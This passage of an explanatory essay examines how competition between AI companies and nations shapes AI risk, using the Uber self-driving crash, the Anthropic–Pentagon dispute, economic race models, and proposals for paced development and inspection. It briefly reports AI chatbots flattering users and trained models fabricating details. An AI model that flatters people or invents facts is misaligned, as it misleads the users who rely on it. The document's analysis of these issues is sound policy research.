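In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A buyer could check that on delivery and leave a bad review. Another trained model gave the death toll in a bombing as 80 instead of 78, an error hardly any reader would notice. Voters may discover a candidate's false claim only after the election, and then have to wait several years to vote again.

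Fact-checkers can make honesty the better strategy by helping a larger share of people find out when a claim is misleading. To do this, they have to publish before people buy or vote, and those people have to see the correction. This gets harder if AI lets people make claims faster than anyone can check them, although AI can also help with the checking.

Subscriptions can also help, because a publisher that depends on renewals gains less from a misleading headline than one paid per click. But subscribers may pay for agreement instead of accuracy. ChatGPT has paying subscribers, and OpenAI still found that its users liked flattery.

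Some people do want candour. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. The others preferred a model that stayed neutral or challenged them, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company could build a business on such customers, but it would probably have a smaller share of the market.

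## Does competition force these choices or only excuse them?

A company that sells a flattering chatbot can say that rivals would take its users if it stopped, and sometimes that is true. One way to check is to imagine a more careful person or organisation in the same position and ask whether the harm would become much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make this comparison when they write that a change in one agent's behaviour would often leave the level of risk basically unchanged. The cause is mainly structural if the risk hardly changes, but if it falls a lot, the actor's own conduct mattered, however strong the pressure was.

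Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster this year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40%, and making one company perfectly safe lowers it only to 37%. With only two companies, the chance is about 10%, and making one of them safe halves it. The same carelessness therefore looks more like a company's own choice, and less like a result of the market's structure, when there are few competitors.

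When there are few companies, a change by one is also unlikely to leave the others' behavior unchanged. If one of the two became safe and the other felt less pressure and halved its own risk, the total would fall to 2.5%. But if the other took over its customers and doubled its risk, the total would be back at 10%. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so one large developer's restraint could easily make the others more or less cautious.

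Passing the test doesn't prove that competition is to blame, either. All ten companies might be careless because none of them understands the danger. To blame competition, one also has to ask whether the same company would have behaved better without rivals.

### Who could have prevented the Uber crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame engineers who, under pressure, had turned off the emergency brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a more complicated account.

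According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But its software switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier movements each time the label changed. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path.

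These technical reasons are compatible with pressure to show progress, since a car that brakes hard for no reason makes a poor demonstration. Citing employees and documents, Business Insider reported that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Khosrowshahi was reportedly considering closing the unit.

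A more careful engineer might have made little difference, because managers who wanted a smooth ride could have given the job to someone else. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been paying attention. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But replacing one operator would have left other pedestrians in nearly as much danger, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars.

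More careful managers could have made the programme safer. Uber had no safety department, and about five months before the crash it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A manager in the unit raised concerns only days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). A leaked email also shows that someone had warned top management about frequent accidents, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018).

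Other companies competed in the same market, yet their cars had failed less often than Uber's for over a year, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted inattentive operators. These changes slowed Uber down, since it now tested at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. But it could have checked its existing videos more often without giving rivals much of an advantage.

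The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal (2019). The engineers and operators worked under pressure, but much of it came from inside Uber, so competition between companies explains only part of what went wrong.

### When is a known risk an accident?

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a disaster an accident makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable. It also excuses developers too easily, since they should have known better and some almost certainly did. Krueger thinks "misuse" is wrong too, because almost nobody wants a disaster, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger also considers most existential risk from AI to be structural, so on this view a harm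 can have structural causes and still be someone's fault.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that people get blamed for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, for example, assigned plenty of blame. This disagreement is partly about what "accident" means, and criminal law has more precise terms.

The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the laws of many American states, ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The worst is acting in order to cause harm, followed by acting while knowing that harm is practically certain. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't. By these definitions, a company that ignores a clear warning may be reckless, and one that never looks for the danger may be negligent.

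Competition can affect whether a risk was justifiable, but a rival taking the same risk is a weak defence on its own. Two drivers who race through a town can both be reckless, even if each sped up only because the other did. Rob Bensinger, replying to Krueger, raised the practical difficulty that researchers who don't feel reckless at work may conclude that warnings about recklessness don't apply to them.

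In the Uber case, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, though Khosrowshahi accepted that it deserved some of the blame, telling staff "we have screwed up" (Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*). Prosecutors charged the operator, who had little say in how Uber ran its tests, with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

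### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Pentagon argued these limits created unacceptable uncertainty for its operations. Anthropic wasn't refusing all military work, since American forces had reportedly used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president.

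The government labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do business with it, even unrelated business. Anthropic sued in March. In August federal judge Rita Lin struck down the label (Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*) and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company through its other business. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

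Anthropic therefore had a choice, though an expensive one. It still sold shares to the public in November, so the blacklisting didn't ruin it. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived.

It is harder to say whether the refusal made these uses of AI less likely, because it is unclear whether another company has accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected. Suppose the military has four possible suppliers, each with a 50% chance of refusing. All four would refuse only about 6% of the time. If one is certain to refuse, that rises to 12.5%. If its example also makes each of the others 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all four refuse is 51%. But if the others see it punished and each becomes only 20% likely to refuse, the chance falls below 1%. Blacklisting one company can therefore affect other suppliers' decisions by changing what they expect to lose if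 they refuse.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if no race is under way. It can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation with a rival look naive, which could help start a real race. In the stag hunt described earlier, a leader would hold back only if more than two-thirds sure that the rival would too. If speeches about winning the race lowered that confidence from 75% to 60%, the leader would rush, and the rival could then cite this as proof that the race was real.

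Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations already use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards. They contrast this with the Cold War, when Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people and that designers should aim for 0.1. This shows that a country in an arms race can still set strict limits on a related technology. But the superpowers were racing to build weapons rather than power stations, so the example is weaker evidence that a country can limit the technology it is racing to build.

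Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that lower standards could weaken the United States, because adversaries could exploit unreliable AI in its weapons and infrastructure. If so, a government that relaxes its tests to stay ahead may end up with a less effective military.

The United States and China may not be racing for the same thing. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, while China's "AI Plus" plan that year focused on spreading AI through industry and public services. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful that language models will lead to superintelligence. But some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, say they are aiming for AGI, and either government could keep a military project secret.

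If China mainly wants AI to be widely used, it is less likely to rush ahead to superintelligence when American developers slow down. The United States could still fall behind in other ways, because a country that uses slightly weaker AI in every factory may gain more than one with better models that few people use. But that would be a reason to spread existing AI faster, not to skip safety tests on the next model.

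When a company says competition forces it to race, its attitude to shared rules can help show whether it is sincere. If it races only because its rivals do, it should usually welcome an enforceable rule that slows everyone down. A company that blames its rivals but opposes any such rule needs to explain why. Support for a rule is weaker evidence of sincerity when the rule would mainly hurt smaller competitors.

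### What experts believe about competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

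Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, and put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 16.6%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they put the chance at 7%. This may mean they think the dangers of competition are fairly easy to reduce, but the survey didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

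These ratings record beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and don't measure how much harm competition causes. The definition the experts read already stated that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they were judging how serious this effect might be, not whether it exists. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that criminals then used for a cyberattack, experts could count the same harm under competition, dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar developers facing stronger and weaker rivals.

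The panel may also be more worried than other experts. Some members volunteered, and specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

The experts rated competition as a severe risk, but still held developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern AI highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the others.

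### What people are still responsible for

In the example with ten companies, each careless company adds only about three percentage points to the chance of disaster. But if the disaster would kill 1,000 people, that adds about 30 deaths on average. A company can truthfully say that stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger, and still be responsible for making it worse.

How much we can reasonably expect someone to give up depends partly on what the sacrifice would achieve. An engineer who resigns may lose a career and be replaced within a week, while a chief executive can often relieve the pressure on staff just by accepting a delay. Executives may be under pressure from investors or rivals, but they decide how much of it to pass on. At Uber, Khosrowshahi could have told the self-driving unit that an awkward test ride wouldn't count against it.

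Even when refusing would achieve nothing, people are responsible for any risk they take beyond what the pressure requires. A company that has to release a product this month may still be able to warn customers about its faults, and an employee who can't stop the release can record an objection. According to Morris, Uber was sometimes misleading about its self-driving programme and its failures. Competition may have made that tempting, but the misleading statements made it harder for outsiders to see the danger and step in.

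## What can relieve the pressure, and what has worked?

Replacing careless managers won't help much if their successors face the same rivals and deadlines. To relieve the pressure, governments or the rivals themselves have to change what decision-makers gain by hurrying, what they know about each other, how long they have to decide, or how many competitors they have.

In the stag hunt described earlier, a new technology raised the payoff for moving first from 3 to 3.5, and a leader who was 75% sure of the rival's restraint switched to rushing. Suppose a regulator now sets a fine of 2 for rushing and catches one offender in four. This lowers the average payoff from rushing by 0.5, so a leader needs to be only 60% sure of the rival's restraint to hold back, down from 80%, and the same leader now does so. If the payoff for moving first rose to 5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and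 a fine averaging more than 1 across all offenders, caught or not, would turn it back into a stag hunt.

### Common rules and liability

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a rule that applies to every AI lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule limits the share of computing power that each lab uses to make its models more capable, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. A rule that raised the share each lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 54%.

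Delay helps this much because Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time, slowing down could increase the risk by exposing people to dangerous systems for longer. The 18 months and the 75% are also judgements, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

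The labs in Gan's model race because the first to finish wins a larger prize and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If racing carries a 75% risk, Gan's figures imply that removing the prize for being first would close over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Making each lab bear all the danger it adds would, by itself, close roughly 60%. If racing carries a 25% risk, removing the prize would close 69% of the gap, and making each lab bear all the danger it adds would close about 80%.

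Liability law can make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, much as the automation tax described earlier would make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that governments could do more to hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, and could limit their access to electricity and water. But liability can't replace rules that apply before any damage occurs, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company and leave it unable to pay for all the harm.

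The closest thing the United States has to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to make AI somewhat safer without slowing the race.

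In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company can sometimes slow its competitors by being the first to commit convincingly to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, though, the other labs slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every lab. With a different kind of prize, they might not slow down at all.

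Both results depend on the first company keeping its word. Anthropic's old promise to pause didn't guarantee this, since the company could rewrite it and did. A commitment would be more convincing if the company faced a penalty for breaking it, for example under a contract with its customers or through a regulator that could withdraw its licence.

### Changing the number of competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that merging companies can make the race safer, because companies with fewer competitors put a smaller share of their resources into speed. Restricting resources such as computing power is less reliable, because its effect depends on whether there are more companies than the critical number described earlier, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Above that number, restricting each company's resources lowers the risk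 of catastrophe when AGI arrives, but below it the restriction raises that risk, because companies with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed.

Restricting resources always delays AGI in this model. When there are few companies, limiting their chips gains time but makes the eventual result more dangerous. That might still be worthwhile if others used the time well. But nobody knows the critical number of companies for the real industry, so a government can't be sure which case it is in. The result also applies to a change in every company's resources, so it is little help in judging American export controls, which mainly restrict Chinese companies.

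UChicago Harris (2026) reports another proposal from the same research, a government-sponsored AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious. But it would also be another competitor, so these benefits depend on it staying cautious when ministers want results. That might be difficult for a government that started the project because it feared falling behind a rival.

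A government could also make winning less valuable without changing the number of companies. If the winner had to share its gains, losing would matter less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between teams doubled the leader's safety level. Gan considers a more radical version in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

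Mergers would make the race safer, but they would do so by giving a few people more power. If two companies controlled the most capable AI, customers would have little choice of supplier, and a worried employee would have only one other such company to join. A government that relied on those companies for its defence might hesitate to regulate them. Even if a country's AI companies merged into one, that company would still have foreign rivals, so the race between countries would continue.

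A pact between companies to delay better models could break competition law, because a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output and raise prices, so Amodei wants a government waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A law that set the pace directly would avoid much of the competition law problem, because companies would be obeying a legal limit rather than making a private deal. Large companies could still lobby for limits that hurt smaller ones most.

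### The slowdown proposed in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing improvements in what AI models can do, so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. Progress would continue and still seem fast. Huamani and Chan describe the plan's three parts.

First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and a limit on how fast AI could advance without checks. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

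Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that can develop better versions of itself would be harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

A company loses much less ground to its rivals when they all agree to a delay than when it delays alone. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and its rival finishes an equally good one in April. If both have to wait 90 days before using their models for research, they start in April and July, so the first keeps its three-month lead. If only the first waits, both start in April and it loses that lead.

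This is also why a speed limit, which would keep the weaker side behind, is easier for the leading country to accept. Amodei compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, but those treaties often gave both sides the same ceiling, so the side with fewer missiles could build up to it. A cap on model capability would similarly let the weaker side catch up while the leader had to stop and wait.

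Both governments rejected a slowdown before their leaders met in Washington, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance. Many in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Amodei had given them some reason to think so by warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger American security.

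The summit ten days later brought a smaller agreement. ABC News reports in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, and that the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

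The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Neither government had agreed to slow development, so the pressure on companies that fear Chinese competition changed little.

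Amodei returned to the subject that month with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies can begin the first three without a treaty, and some already have. The last two are much harder to keep up if foreign competitors don't accept them.

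### What would inspectors have to see?

Rivals may slow down without a treaty if they can see what the others are doing and believe the danger is large enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once either company's AI gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

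Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 30% a year, while keeping pace with safety research allows 20%. If getting ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster, the companies do better by pacing together when that risk is above about 10% a year. Even then, they may not do it. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, so what the companies expect of each other matters. When it is high, only pacing is stable.

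Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can use a model internally for months before rivals find out can build a larger lead before they respond, so it has more reason to race ahead. Inspectors would therefore need to see a company's internal models as well as the ones it sells. Openness also carries a risk, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level may race harder, as some of the theoretical models described earlier predict.

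Chips are the easiest part to count, because few companies make advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. The commentary *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. This limit would be crude but fairly easy to check. It would weaken over time, because a country could replace its old chips with ones that do more computation with the same power.

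Sales records help too, but they can miss chips that a buyer smuggles or rents abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. American sales records will show less about China's chip supply as that effort succeeds.

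If governments know how many chips are available for a secret training run, they can estimate how large it could be. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any run that uses more than 10^27 calculations, and each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second. A site with 100,000 chips could reach that threshold in about 116 days, while a hidden site with 10,000 would need more than three years. But if better methods cut the calculations needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a run of a size that was safely below the threshold when governments agreed on it could be dangerous two years later, so they would have to keep lowering the threshold.

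Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, since the same data centre can train a new model at night and answer customers' questions during the day. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the massive infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor. Inspectors could check a site's records against its electricity use and network traffic, because traditional training needs constant communication among thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Researchers have proposed chips that keep tamper-resistant records of their work, but governments would need to be able to trust those records even when the owner of the chips wanted to cheat.

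The speed limit on self-improvement depends on monitoring how companies use their models internally, which is the hardest part to observe. Inspectors would have to know which models write code and run experiments, how much of the research they do, and whether staff still check the results. An evaluator inside the company can learn this from logs and interviews, as METR did at Anthropic. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's best evidence the public could see. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their commitments, auditing will be voluntary and under company control. China would be unlikely to accept the word of evaluators invited by American companies, and neither country would want the other's inspectors reading its research plans.

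It is already possible to check large data centres from outside and, with the owner's permission, to check research from inside. An international slowdown would require research checks that a distrustful rival could accept, and these don't yet exist. Some experts in the volume by Kreps and colleagues conclude that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One alternative they raise is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

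### Human control and military incidents

Governments can reduce the danger of a misunderstanding without limiting AI. They can use confidence-building measures, which are promises, notices and conversations that help each side predict what the other will do. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, but the statement included no inspections or penalties.

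In Shenzhen two years later, Trump and Xi agreed on something broader. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, and then that no "major" operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might leave out an air-defence system firing at a single aircraft. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Even a precise promise would be hard to check, because human approval can be a formality.

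Horowitz has helped develop a more practical proposal, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Before then, American and Soviet warships had been passing dangerously close to each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, and it survived some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because captains on both sides wanted to avoid accidents.

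A similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft could set minimum distances, require signals that show when a vehicle is operating by itself, and specify whom to call when one behaves unexpectedly. It would help most where these vehicles meet often. Cyberattacks are harder to cover because the two sides may not agree that an incident has happened.

The new channel between Washington and Beijing could help officials tell accidents from attacks, if a call is more likely after an accident. Suppose an American AI breaks into a Chinese ministry, and Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that someone ordered it to. They expect the United States to report 80% of real accidents promptly, but to make a false report after only 20% of deliberate attacks. If the Americans call, the officials should lower their estimate to about 27%. If the officials expect a call just as often after an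 attack, because the attacker would want to cover its tracks, their estimate should stay at 60%. An agreement could make such calls more believable by requiring the caller to hand over the AI's logs and shut it down within a fixed time.

### A treaty that lasted and one that ended

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries later strengthened it from a partial cut to a near-complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations joined.

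Countries and companies had several reasons to comply. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone, because protecting the ozone layer would prevent skin cancer. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and companies already under strict rules wanted their foreign rivals to face the same ones. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more valuable as more countries joined. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and a fund paid much of their costs.

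Cheating could also be detected, because countries reported how much they produced and traded, and scientists measured the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government strengthened enforcement, and emissions fell.

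AI has no equivalent of that air sample, since a data centre gives off much the same heat whether it is training a banned model or storing photographs. There is also no substitute that gives a company most of the profit from the strongest AI without the danger. The trade rule is easier to copy, because countries that supply chips could refuse to sell them to anyone who rejected inspections, though this would have less effect on a country that made its own chips.

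The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because it dealt with a military race between two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. The ban protected each country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It also saved them money, because each expected the other to answer any defence by building more missiles.

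A national defence needed large radars, which took years to build and which satellites could see. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with this surveillance. In 1983 the Americans spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the rules. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty survived this serious violation because the cheating was slow and the Americans saw it long before it could change the balance of power.

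The treaty ended when one side no longer wanted it. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. Those states had never been parties to the treaty. By then the Soviet Union was gone, and American leaders worried less about provoking Russia.

An agreement between the United States and China on AI could fail for similar reasons if a third country began to catch up, or if either side came to believe it could win safely. The notice period would also matter more. Nobody could build a national missile defence in six months, but a country with automated AI research might gain a large lead in that time, especially if it had prepared in secret. Each country would find it easier to sign if it could restart its own projects quickly, or if it had prepared to withstand a rival's lead,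 as Frelinger and Mueller propose.
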